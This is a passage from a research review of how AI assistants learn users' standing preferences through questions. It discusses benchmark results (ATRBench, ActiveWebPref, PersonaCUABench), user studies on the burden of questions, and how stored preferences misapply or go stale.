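| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 91.0 | 0.51 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.1 | 32.0 | 26.5 | 96.7 | 0.80 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20.3 | 19.4 | 25.3 | 93.0 | 0.01 | 8.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 18.2 | 82.5 | 0.00 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0 | 21.2 | 23.9 | 89.5 | 0.01 | 8.6 |
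| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 93.0 | 0.05 | 10.4 |

The models passed 15.0 to 23.7 per cent of the later tasks with no instruction and 82.5 to 96.7 per cent when given the rule. Allowing them to ask a question, or requiring them to, closed no more than about a sixth of that gap for any model.

Wu and colleagues give no separate question rate for models that had no instruction, but their appendix allows an estimate. They logged 4,838 standing-rule questions across the three conditions with learning sessions. Multiplying the published rates for the permission and required-question conditions by the number of sessions gives about 4,856, slightly more than the total because the rates are rounded. Even with the largest possible rounding error, the eight models could hardly have asked more than a few dozen standing-rule questions in the 4,544 sessions without an instruction, which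 is fewer than one per hundred sessions. This fits the scarcity of such questions in the Claude Code data, although neither figure is a direct count.

### Not asking, asking about the wrong thing, and not using the answer

An assistant can fail one of these later tasks because it never asked, because its questions didn't cover the rule, or because it had the answer and didn't use it. The four conditions let us estimate how much each cause matters.

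Without an instruction about asking, nearly all of the models' failures came from not asking. When told they could ask, only the two Gemini models did so often, in roughly half and four-fifths of their sessions. The other six asked at most 0.14 questions per session. It's unclear whether those six were wrong to ask so rarely. They had been told that questions use up the user's patience, so not asking might be reasonable if most questions seemed likely to turn up nothing. The pass rates don't settle this because they don't penalize models for the questions a user has to answer.

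When required to ask a question, seven of the eight models did so about once per session, while MiniMax M2.7 mostly ignored the instruction. Only 6.0 to 10.4 per cent of the seven models' questions were about a hidden rule. There were two sessions for every rule, so an assistant that always picked the right subject could have learned every rule by asking in half its sessions. Claude Opus 4.7, which found the most rules, asked each user about 29 questions and uncovered about two of their 14 rules.

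Models asked better questions when asking was optional. Claude Opus 4.7 then asked in about one session in seven, and 22.4 per cent of its questions were hits, compared with 8.9 per cent when it had to ask every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more questions when required to, but found only 11.3 per cent of the rules, compared with 13.3 per cent when it could choose. A model that must ask after every task presumably often has nothing good to ask.

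Failure to use the answer was a smaller problem. When required to ask, the seven models that complied followed between 70 and 87 per cent of the rules they had learned, excluding rules whose subject never came up in a learning session. That is a little below the oracle results, perhaps because the oracle condition gives the model one relevant sentence, while here it must find the answer in the transcripts of 22 to 38 sessions. Four models learned enough rules in the permission condition for a comparison, and all four followed a larger share of them there than when they had to ask. Wu and colleagues report this difference without claiming that the extra questions caused it.

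When required to ask questions, the eight models uncovered an average of 11.7 per cent of the rules and followed about 70 per cent of those. Following all the rules they uncovered would have raised their pass rates by roughly three or four points, whereas the average gap between the no-instruction and oracle conditions is 71 points. Nearly all of the remaining loss therefore comes from rules the models never learned. Since they were asking questions in every session, they missed those rules because they asked about other things.

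The required question also helped more with rules about messages, where it raised the pass rate from 48 to 61 per cent, than with rules about shopping, where it raised the rate from 8 to only 11 per cent. An assistant can guess that someone might have a rule about drafting or archiving, because there are few things to do with a message. A shopping rule could concern almost any property of a product, and some, such as a preference for locally adapted native plants, are not obvious to ask about.

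### What counts as the wrong question

A hit rate of 6 to 10 per cent may understate how many of the questions were useful. GPT-5.4 proposed 496 rules, and the checks removed 212 of them, some because a careful assistant would follow them anyway and others because they didn't correspond cleanly to one action or didn't produce a good test task. An assistant that asked about one of the discarded rules would presumably be told that the user didn't mind, as would one that asked how formal its messages should be, although many people would have a firm answer to that question.

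Some of those misses are rightly counted, because the answer is no use if the user wants what the assistant would have done anyway. But when a question was about a preference that would have changed the assistant's behaviour and wasn't among the 284, counting it as a miss makes the models look worse than they were. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the question rates and the number of rules found depend partly on which kinds of preference a model tends to consider. GPT-5.4 wrote the rules, which might have given it an advantage, but its hit rate of 9.4 per cent was ordinary.

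Broad questions also do worse here than they might with a person, because the checking model matches each question to at most one rule. A person asked "How do you like me to handle invitations?" might mention crowds, work events and their sister's parties in one answer, but the simulated user could supply only one of these.

Wu and colleagues checked the matching by reviewing 100 hits and 100 misses by hand. Ten of the hits were wrong, and four of the misses should have been hits. Because there were about nine times as many misses as hits, correcting for both kinds of error across all 4,838 questions would raise the overall hit rate from about 10 per cent to about 12.5 per cent. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on just four errors in a sample of 100, but the correction would have to be far larger for most of the questions to count as hits.

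### What the pass rates can't show

The pass rates for models with no instruction depend heavily on how Wu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only rules that run against an assistant's obvious default. They also tried out each later task and kept it only if a model that knew the rule usually chose the right action and a model that didn't know it usually failed to. Because this selection favours tasks that models fail without the rule, the 15 to 24 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often an assistant would go against a real user's wishes.

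Many of the tasks also deliberately include attractive wrong options. In one example from the task-writing instructions, the user likes outings to share a theme, in this case nature. The right choice is a garden. The alternatives include a distant overlook, which also fits the theme, and a temple and a café with high ratings. A model without the rule has good reason to choose the café.

The test includes only rules that would matter if the assistant learned them. This selection can't explain why the models uncovered so few rules, and it makes the test a fair measure of whether assistants learn rules that matter. The test doesn't show how many such rules a person has.

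The simulated users in ATRBench also never volunteer a rule or complain about a default. Real users do complain, at least in programming, so ATRBench understates how well an assistant that learns well from corrections would do with them.

One author checked 100 of the rules and found no session in which the user stated a rule outright. For 19 of them, though, the learning sessions contained at least two choices consistent with the rule, so an attentive model might have inferred it without asking. In three cases a model could pass the later task without knowing the rule, and in eight the rule didn't single out one correct action. Wu and colleagues argue that these faults make the gap look smaller than it is, since some raise the score of a model that doesn't know the rule and the others lower the score of one that does. That seems right, but the faults could also make models look less inclined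 to ask than they are, because a model that has spotted a pattern has less reason to ask about it.

The main results come from running each model once under each condition. Wu and colleagues later ran two of the models three more times, and the gap between the no-instruction and oracle conditions was at least 62.7 points in every run. Small differences are much less certain. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 26.5 per cent of the tasks with a required question in the main run but averaged 31.6 per cent in the repeats. GPT-5.4 asked almost nothing in the permission condition, and its drop of less than two points there is probably noise.

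### Newer models and clarifying questions

All eight models in ATRBench date from May 2026 or earlier, and the companies have since replaced most of them. The best recent figures come from *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a test of clarifying questions. It gave nine models 74 web tasks, 38 to find information and 36 to take an action, such as sending an email or booking a stay. A simulated user with one of 44 invented profiles rewrote each task in their own words and could leave out details. The assistant saw only the rewritten request and could ask up to five questions.

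Each case is a single task, and nothing carries over to the next. The questions are therefore clarifying questions, with some requests for permission, and the rates below don't directly measure how often models ask about standing rules. The second and third columns show the percentage of cases in which the model asked at least once.

| Model | Information tasks | Action tasks | Questions in total | Aimed at something the user left out |
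|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 122 | 27% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% | 96 | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% | 55 | 36% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% | 64 | 23% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% | 31 | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 65 | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 9 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 9 | 33% |

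On information tasks, where users left out the most, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked questions in more than 5 per cent of cases. Of all 609 questions the models asked, 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had left out, 53 per cent were about one the user had already stated, and 23 per cent were unrelated to any requirement.

Some of the questions in the 53 per cent were probably confirmations the user wanted, rather than signs of inattention. On action tasks, models asked in 78 per cent of the cases where the user wanted to review the work first, mostly to get confirmation, and in only 16 per cent of those where the user wanted the assistant to go ahead. "Shall I send this offer at the price you named?" concerns something the user has already stated, but it is also what a cautious user asked for. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 53 per cent were confirmations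 of this kind.

They also repeated the test with GPT-6 Astra under an instruction to ask at least one question before acting, which resembles the required question in ATRBench. The model asked questions on 100 per cent of the rewritten requests, up from 38 per cent, and averaged 2.4 questions per case. On those requests, it met an average of 42.1 per cent of the requirements, compared with 43.4 per cent without the instruction, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In both tests, making a model ask more questions did little to make it ask about the missing information.

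In *PersonaCUABench*, though, the simulated users were partly to blame. Of their answers, 78 per cent added details that weren't in the original task and 9 per cent contradicted it. In one case, the assistant asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The model passed when it received the original instruction and asked nothing.

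Questions could also have fixed less in these tasks than in ATRBench, where the missing preference matters in every task. Li and colleagues examined 1,230 cases in which a model did worse on a user's rewritten request than on the original. In about 60 per cent of them, the model acted on what the user said but got some of it wrong. Only 17 per cent lost points purely on requirements the user had never mentioned, so asking too little was a minor fault.

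Newer models can clarify thoroughly when they can see from a job what is missing. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 software jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and told nine models to question a simulated client before building anything. Each model then answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5 per cent, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3 and Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0. These scores also reflect what the models read in the client's files or worked out for themselves, so they don't measure only how well the models questioned the client.

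The contrast with ATRBench may still reflect a difference between the tasks. When a program is half-specified, the assistant can go through the visible gaps one by one, such as an input format nobody has named. A finished restaurant booking leaves no such gaps, so the assistant has to imagine future tasks and guess where this user might differ from most people. If that is the main obstacle, models won't necessarily overcome it by getting better at clarifying. But the two tests use different models, instructions and scoring, and a newer model might be better at imagining future tasks.

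No one appears to have published a repeat of ATRBench with models released since May 2026. Two papers from October 2026 run related tests. Wang and colleagues test questions meant for later tasks, but questions are asked only if a calculation of their value favors it, so the results don't show what a model would do unprompted. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) follows simulated users through 99 sessions over four months and tests whether an assistant learns how each user wants it to interact with them. Five of each user's 28 preferences change during that time. Every task leads to a decision that depends on one of these preferences, so the assistant doesn't have to come up with the subject on its own, which was the hardest part of ATRBench.

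Repeating ATRBench would not be very expensive. Wu and colleagues estimate that building the test and running all eight models cost about $3,550 at list prices. The main run took about a day and a half.

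## What more questions do to learning and satisfaction

An assistant that asks more questions usually learns more about its user, but the gain can be small. In ATRBench, requiring a question in every session raised the share of hidden rules that models found from 4.5 to only 11.7 per cent. The test doesn't count the user's time against the assistant, so it can't show whether even this gain was worth the extra questions. Wang and colleagues did count the user's time in ActiveWebPref, the simulated benchmark on which they tested Active Preference Acquisition, their procedure for choosing what to ask.

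### Putting a price on each question

The main comparison covers 180 simulated users, each with 27 attributes, such as a preferred seat or cuisine. The assistant starts with a little under half of each user's attributes. It then carries out ten tasks per user, drawn from 16 kinds, such as booking flights, choosing gifts and arranging meetings. Each task is a choice between invented options, and a program picks the one that looks best based on the information the assistant has. All the tested versions of the assistant use this program, so they differ only in what they ask and when.

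A choice that breaks one of the user's firm requirements, such as a price limit, scores 0. Any other choice scores

0.2 + 0.8 × (0.3 × quality + 0.7 × fit)

Quality is how good the option would be for anybody, and fit is how well it matches the user's softer preferences. Both run from 0 to 1, and if a task involves no soft preferences, quality counts in full. Ten tasks can therefore score at most 10 in total. Net utility, the main measure, is what remains after the penalties for asking:

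net utility = total task score − 0.5 × asking costs − 0.25 × disclosure risk

Each attribute has a fixed asking cost, which applies even if the user refuses to answer. The disclosure risk depends on how sensitive the attribute is and applies only if the user does answer. These are the averages per user:

| How the assistant chose its questions | Questions | Task score | Penalties | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
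| Asked nothing | 0 | 6.289 | 0 | 6.289 |
| Counted only the current task | 2.0 | 6.853 | 0.189 | 6.664 |
| Oracle | 2.1 | 7.265 | 0.207 | 7.058 |
| Active Preference Acquisition | 3.7 | 7.109 | 0.354 | 6.755 |
| Let a language model judge what was important | 11.3 | 7.080 | 1.449 | 5.631 |
| Asked everything | 13.5 | 7.263 | 2.345 | 4.918 |

Asking everything made the assistant better at its tasks, but far fewer questions could have achieved most of that improvement. After the penalties, users were worse off than if the assistant had asked nothing.

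The oracle asked almost the same number of questions as the assistant that considered only the current task, yet its net utility was 0.39 higher. It knew the answers and later tasks in advance, so it could pick questions that would improve a choice. Only 3 per cent of its questions brought no benefit within the ten tasks, compared with 31 per cent for the current-task assistant. That assistant had to estimate a question's value by averaging over the possible answers, and the real answer often left its choice unchanged. It also didn't ask about preferences that were worth learning only if used repeatedly.

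Few of the answers mattered to the task score. Each user had about 14 unknown attributes, and the oracle's roughly two well-chosen questions raised the score as much as asking about all of them. A real assistant shouldn't be expected to match the oracle, because it can't see the answers before it asks.

Asking badly chosen questions gave worse results than asking none. Wang and colleagues reran several simple rules for choosing questions, with the burden of questions on each user capped at the level Active Preference Acquisition had reached for that user. Choosing at random gave a net utility of 6.234, and letting a language model choose by importance gave 6.188, both below the 6.289 for asking nothing. Without the cap, the language model asked about every unknown distractor (an attribute, such as favourite colour, that never affects a task). The model, Qwen3-8B, was small, and a larger one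 might choose better.

One simple rule did nearly as well as the full procedure, scoring 6.683 against 6.755, though the difference was statistically significant. The rule was to ask about whatever could most improve a choice in any one kind of task, ignoring how often such tasks would come up. In this benchmark, working out which facts would change a decision seems to have mattered more than forecasting how often the decision would recur.

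### Why the number of tasks matters

Active Preference Acquisition beat the current-task assistant by 0.091 over ten tasks, which is weak evidence that taking later tasks into account helps. The table lists this and several other comparisons. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good, corrected for the number of comparisons made together.

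| Users | Tasks | Advantage | 95% interval | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 180 | 10 | 0.091 | 0.019 to 0.174 | 0.0615 |
| All 180 | 20 | 0.175 | 0.047 to 0.327 | 0.247 |
| 71 with an amortization-dependent preference | 10 | 0.148 | 0.003 to 0.324 | 0.074 |
| 120 with an amortization-dependent preference | 20 | 0.263 | 0.071 to 0.479 | 0.021 |
| 60 selected for having many | 10 | 0.354 | 0.194 to 0.533 | 0.0025 |
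| 60 selected for having many | 20 | 1.296 | 0.786 to 1.834 | 0.0025 |

An amortization-dependent preference is worth asking about only if it will be used repeatedly. Over ten tasks, 71 of the 180 users had one worth asking about. The current-task assistant missed little with the other 109, so the average advantage over it across all users is small and hard to distinguish from chance. Over 20 tasks, more preferences are reused enough to justify a question, 120 users have at least one, and the advantage among those users is clearer.

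The advantage for all users is larger at 20 tasks than at ten, but its p-value of 0.247 was heavily corrected because it came from a batch of 15 comparisons, whereas the 0.021 came from a batch of two. Counting later tasks probably helps the average user a little over 20 tasks and helps users with amortization-dependent preferences more. The last two rows confirm that the mechanism works when there are many such preferences to find, but Wang and colleagues had to generate 16,560 users to get those 60, so the large advantage is weak evidence about typical users.

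The procedure also asked too many questions. Over 20 tasks, it acquired 80 per cent of the amortization-dependent preferences, compared with 45 per cent for the oracle and 5 per cent for the current-task assistant. But the oracle's answers improved task scores more, by 0.37 per user compared with 0.31 for the procedure, so an assistant can learn more about its user but help them less.

These results don't show whether asking early is better. The oracle always waited until the first use of an amortization-dependent preference to ask about it, but its tie-breaking rule favoured waiting, which made this likely. Ties are common in ActiveWebPref because a question carries the same penalty on any day and the user is always available to answer. If the rule had favoured asking early, the oracle would presumably have asked about many of the same preferences sooner and scored the same.

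Active Preference Acquisition asked about 46 per cent of these preferences before their first use. It also had an extra chance to ask before the first task, so we can't attribute its advantage over the current-task assistant to timing either.

### How much depends on the price

The ranking by net utility depends on the penalties, which Wang and colleagues chose. If the assistants had asked the same questions but every penalty were multiplied by the same number, asking everything would rank highest, excluding the oracle, for multipliers below about 0.08. Active Preference Acquisition would lead between about 0.08 and 1.55, and the current-task assistant between about 1.55 and 3. Asking nothing would lead above about 3.

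These boundaries are approximate, because an assistant that used higher penalties in its calculations would also ask fewer questions. The conclusion that asking everything is a bad policy is robust, since it holds unless users mind questions less than a tenth as much as Wang and colleagues assumed. The benefit of counting later tasks is less robust. Over ten tasks, there is no net benefit if users mind questions only about 50% more than assumed.

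Nobody can determine the right multiplier by simulation, because a simulated user shows annoyance only if its designer programs it to. Studies with people give some idea of how they react to questions, but nearly all of those studies are about questions on the task at hand.

### How many questions people will answer

People will answer quite a few questions if the answers visibly help. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), paid participants looked for an assigned product by answering questions about it with "yes", "no" or "not sure". They first read the product's description, which then disappeared. After each answer, the system showed the 16 products it now ranked highest, and participants could stop at any time.

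One group of 53 people used a version that received the correct answer regardless of what they said, while another 48 people used a version that relied on their real answers, including mistakes.

| | Correct answers supplied | Real answers used |
|---|---|---|
| Average questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
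| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |
| Would use such a system in future | 61% | 40% |

The group that answered more questions was less satisfied, but the number of questions may not be the reason. Wrong answers misdirected the search, so those participants also got worse results and stranger questions, and the experiment can't separate these effects. It does cast doubt on assuming a fixed penalty per question, because fatigue was a much more common reason for stopping in the group that answered more.

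Participants gave wrong answers 12 to 17 per cent of the time, even though they had just read the description. This matters for the simulated results, in which users always report their preferences correctly. A person asked about a future flight has only a vague sense of what they like and no description to remember, so they could well be wrong more often.

The questions took about seven seconds each to answer, and almost everybody found them easy. This is probably a low estimate of the effort that questions about standing rules require, because participants could see the list of products improve after each answer, whereas someone who answers a question about a standing rule may wait weeks to see any effect.

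### Better questions and needless ones

*CollabLLM* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison of asking well with asking a lot. It describes a method for training a language model to account for how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation. In a user study, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: an ordinary model (Llama-3.1-8B), the same model instructed to ask follow-up and clarifying questions, or a model given the new training.

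People who used the trained model finished in 10.4 per cent less time than those with the ordinary one, and 15.6 per cent less than those with the model instructed to ask questions. The instructed model therefore took people about 6 per cent longer to use than the ordinary one. One participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over." A user of the trained model praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", and 64 per cent of its users found it highly engaging, compared with 43 per cent for the ordinary model.

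However, participants' ratings of the conversation, taken every three turns, rose over time for both models that asked questions but fell in the later turns for the ordinary model. Even the model that asked repetitive questions seems to have kept people more involved than one that just agreed with them.

The training may have improved the conversation in other ways, so the results don't show the effect of the questions alone. In a separate test in *CollabLLM*, the trained model asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent for the ordinary model. But it also asked for clarification on 28 per cent of clear questions, up from 10 per cent. A developer who wants an assistant to miss fewer chances to ask should also expect more needless questions.

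The number of answers offered with a question also matters. Search engines such as Bing sometimes respond to a vague search with a clarifying question and a few answers to click. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that users were less satisfied when there were only two answers, but no number above two was consistently best. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) likewise found that people engaged about equally with questions offering three or more answers. An assistant asking about a standing rule might do better offering more than "always" and "never", since many people's rules have conditions.

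The number of questions can also be a poor guide to the effort of answering them. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compared ways of finding out how people want an assistive robot to behave. In one method, they made 153 comparisons between pairs of settings. In another, they watched the robot on video and commented in their own words. People found commenting much less burdensome on every scale used. Few designers would ask anyone to make 153 comparisons, so this is a weak baseline, but the result suggests that one open question could replace several narrow ones without tiring the user.

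### Satisfied users check less

An assistant that asks questions can make people happier without serving them better. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, who each worked through three everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds, planning a trip or renting a flat. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it answered, and answered the other half straight away.

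Each decision came with three firm requirements, which stayed on the screen. Of the three answers a participant received, one met all the requirements and the other two each broke one. For example, a participant who needed a smart lock fitted within a week might say they preferred to install it themselves, and the assistant would recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
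|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered to them, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People didn't find the questions a burden. They rated the effort of answering at 2.8 out of 7 on average, and the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10. As intended, the questions also reduced requests to change an answer for reasons of taste, from 19 to 11 per cent of cases.

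But participants also let more mistakes through. Among those who had answered questions, 60 per cent accepted a faulty answer when the fault was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 per cent when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once people have discussed part of a decision and can see their preference in the answer, they treat that part as settled. For example, someone who sees that a lock suits their wish to install it might not check the delivery date.

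This experiment can't show whether people were more satisfied because the assistant asked or because its answer suited them better, since it followed participants' stated preferences when it asked and chose between the options at random when it didn't. This matters for standing rules because a question about future bookings should please people at once if they simply like being consulted. If they like the better answer instead, the question interrupts them now and won't make them more satisfied until a relevant booking comes along.

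The result also suggests that if developers optimise an assistant's questions for satisfaction ratings, or for how often users accept its work without changes, the assistant could score well partly by making people less careful. Total task scores of the kind Wang and colleagues computed avoid this problem, but developers can compute them only when they know the user's real preferences.

### Stopping to have work checked

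The timing of a question can also affect how people feel about it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied when an agent should pause during a long task and ask the user to confirm its work so far. Most agents leave this until the end. In a preliminary study, seven of eight participants disliked that, because one early mistake could ruin everything after it.

Zhou and colleagues treat the choice of when to check an agent's work as a matter of saving time. Each check takes the user a moment, but checking less often makes errors slower to find and repair. The user has to look back through the steps since the last check to find the first error, and the agent then redoes the work from there. Their method estimates how likely each step is to succeed and how long each activity takes, then works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the shortest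 expected total time.

In one five-step example, the first three steps succeed 70 per cent of the time and the last two 85 per cent. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the method schedules checks after the second, third and fifth. It skips the fourth because an error there is less likely and would leave little to redo.

Forty-eight people then tried both arrangements on simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. With checks along the way, they finished in 229 seconds on average, 13.54 per cent less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine of them (81 per cent) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77 per cent disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow.

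Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29 per cent when the agent went wrong early and by 2 per cent when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when the mistake came late. The experimenters planted an error in six of every seven trials. At the success rates they gave the method, only about two-thirds of tasks would contain one, so the trials made checking look somewhat more useful than it would be at those rates. Checking would help even less with a more reliable agent.

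Unlike answers to standing-rule questions, these confirmations apply only to the current job. The study therefore supports interrupting people when doing so can prevent wasted work, but it doesn't show that they would welcome a question about work they haven't requested yet.

Participants' comments suggest that the right number of interruptions varies. They wanted more checks on elaborate tasks, such as planning a trip, and fewer on groceries. One compared the agent to a new employee whose work they would inspect closely at first and less once it had proved reliable. If people feel the same about questions, they might tolerate more of them early on, when the assistant's mistakes are easier to forgive and the answers can help with more later tasks.

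### Asking people about lasting knowledge

*EgoAsk* (2026) comes closest to testing standing-rule questions on people. Participants taught a household robot personal knowledge about objects, which it could use later to fetch the right thing. In one arrangement, they decided for themselves what to tell it. In another, the robot asked questions after the task, and in the third, it asked during the task. Afterwards, they rated two kinds of burden, with higher figures meaning more of it:

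| | User decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot still didn't know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Being interrupted | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

This result suggests that questions can reduce the user's work. People who had to decide what to teach kept wondering what they had left out, and the robot's questions relieved them of much of that. The same could apply to custom instructions, because anyone who tries to fill in a blank box for standing rules carefully has to work out what the assistant doesn't know.

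Asking afterwards seems better, since it brought nearly all of the relief and felt no more interrupting than having no questions. But it also created the greatest need for participants to recall the situation the question was about. An assistant that asks about a standing rule at the end of a task should probably remind the user what prompted it ("You moved two meetings to the afternoon today. Do you generally prefer afternoons?").

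Teaching a robot is a special case because people who do it expect questions. Someone who wants an assistant to book a hotel hasn't agreed to teach it, and may be less grateful for questions that help it learn.

### What happens over weeks

Nobody appears to have published a study in which real users answered questions about their lasting preferences over several weeks, with some users getting more questions than others. A few studies are partly relevant. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), people judged a personalised assistant that offers help unprompted, but 34 of them compared its responses to storyboards of everyday situations rather than using it in daily life.

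*Tailored to you* (2026) followed people who talked to a chatbot over several sessions. In every group, participants came to see it as more competent and useful, felt closer to it and volunteered more information about themselves. The study doesn't establish that closeness caused the disclosure. But if people tell an assistant more as they get used to it, an assistant that asks 20 questions in the first week may be asking for things users would have volunteered by the second month. Users might also answer more willingly by then, which would be another reason to spread the questions out.

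*Why Bother Me Again?* addresses the burden of repeated questions and needless confirmations, but its four months of sessions are simulated. The only users are four characters adapted from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. They keep notes on the assistant, such as "it tends to over-explain", and a user who has corrected the same mistake twice may react more sharply the third time. The benchmark is a demanding test of an assistant's memory, but it can't show how quickly real people lose patience, because its designers wrote the impatience into the simulated users.

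The benchmark gives each user settings for 14 aspects of the assistant's behaviour, including how it asks for missing information, and about a third of these settings differ between work and private life. How often a user wants to be asked may also vary from one part of their life to another, which a single penalty per question doesn't account for. Someone might be glad to settle rules for their work calendar but resent the same questions about their family.

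The simulations measure how much answers improve later decisions, but they rely on assumptions about how much the questions burden the user. The studies with people measure reactions to questions, but mostly within a single sitting: about 15 minutes for the confirmation study, 17 for the one with faulty answers and 28 for the writing study. It is unknown how satisfaction changes with the number of standing-rule questions over a month. It is also unknown whether people who answer more of these questions get better help, since no experiment with people has tracked how their answers affect later tasks.

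*Long-term Measurements* (2026) reviews the methods researchers could use. Field studies observe people in ordinary use but don't control what the assistant does. Simulations can run for any length of time. Randomised trials allow control but typically last only weeks, which may be enough here. In ActiveWebPref, the advantage of counting later tasks became clearer at 20 tasks, which a daily user would reach in under a month. A trial could assign people to an assistant that asks no standing-rule questions, one a week or one a day, then record how often they correct its work and how many turn the questions off.

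## Whether a stored rule stays right, and who agreed to it

A user can answer a question about a standing rule truthfully, and the assistant can still store the wrong rule. Someone who says they like an aisle seat might like it only when they fly alone, and want the window when they fly with their small daughter. The rule can also be too broad. If a user says "delete this stuff" about a clothing shop's emails, the assistant might store a rule to delete all promotional email, including offers from a theatre the user goes to every month.

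A rule can also stop applying. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The user has no reason to mention the bicycle again, but the assistant shouldn't plan next week's commute by bike.

### Preferences that hold only in some contexts

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can work out which of a user's preferences applies to a new request. In one example, a researcher wants help revising papers. When working with Dr Chen, the researcher wants to focus on classical methods because the two have disagreed before. When working with Dr Park, who favours computational methods, the researcher is happy to use them. Any single rule about methods would be wrong for one of the collaborators.

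The benchmark has 756 interaction histories based on 252 invented people. Each history contains eight past conversations followed by a new request. The simulated user names the context at the start of a conversation but reveals the preference gradually, through complaints about the model's replies. The model must then state the preference that applies to the new request. Kim and colleagues split the true preference and the model's version into short checklists and compare them. Precision measures how much of the model's version is correct, and recall measures how much of the true preference the model's version covers.

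The table gives the average score of the ten models they tested, combining precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the history contains | Average score |
|---|---|
| The relevant preference, with no opposite one planted | 42 |
| An opposite preference in another context | 40 |
| An opposite preference in the same context, since changed | 47 |
| Only the relevant conversations (oracle) | 67 |

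The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 49 per cent precision and 65 per cent recall, so about half of the preferences it attributed to the user didn't apply to the request. Finding the right conversations seems to have been a large part of the difficulty. Kim and colleagues examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, and 86 per cent used a preference from the wrong context. Models had much less trouble acting on the true preference when they were given it. Nine of the ten scored about 8.7 or more out of 10 for satisfying it.

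Most models did best on cases where a preference had changed, which Kim and colleagues had expected to be the hardest. This is probably because the models gave more weight to recent conversations, and in these histories the current preference always came after the old one. The same tendency would cause errors if the researcher had last worked with Dr Park and now wanted help with Dr Chen's paper.

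All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and the simulated users hinted at their preferences instead of stating them. If an assistant asked about a standing rule and the user answered directly, it would not have to interpret hints, but it would still have to judge whether the rule applies to the current case.

*PairPref* (2026) tests whether a model can judge when a stored preference applies. Each test keeps the preference and the request the same but changes the situation, so that the model should apply the preference in one version and set it aside in the other. The possible replies include one that departs from the preference openly and one that does so without comment. Without a comment, a user can't tell whether the assistant forgot the rule or decided that it didn't apply. *Weaver* (Shi, 2026) tries to improve this judgement. The software gathers evidence from past conversations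 and checks which preferences belong to the same time and situation as the request. It outperformed leading alternatives, particularly on the PersonaMem benchmark.

A stored preference can also affect decisions it was never about. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) used 20 scenarios in which the user faced a choice that depended on their values. With nothing relevant in memory, models told the user which option to take without explaining the trade-off in at most 3 per cent of answers. With a stored preference for short answers, they did so in 3 to 38 per cent, depending on the model. Someone who asks for short answers may still want to make their own decisions.

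### When the user's life changes

People's preferences change fairly often, but most life events leave most preferences unchanged. *HorizonBench* includes a 13-week study of 160 people. Participants named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again afterwards. Of the 470 experiences with complete ratings, 17.5 per cent shifted two to five of the six preferences by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

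In the benchmark, simulated users mention such events without stating what they now prefer. For example, a user who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then wants direct advice. The model has to choose among five replies, one of which suits the old preference. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 25 models in the main test, chose correctly 52.8 per cent of the time.

In that test, models had a small but real tendency to stick with the old preference. They chose it in 29 per cent of their wrong answers, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly. They did badly on both changed and unchanged preferences, and were only 2.7 points less accurate on the changed ones.

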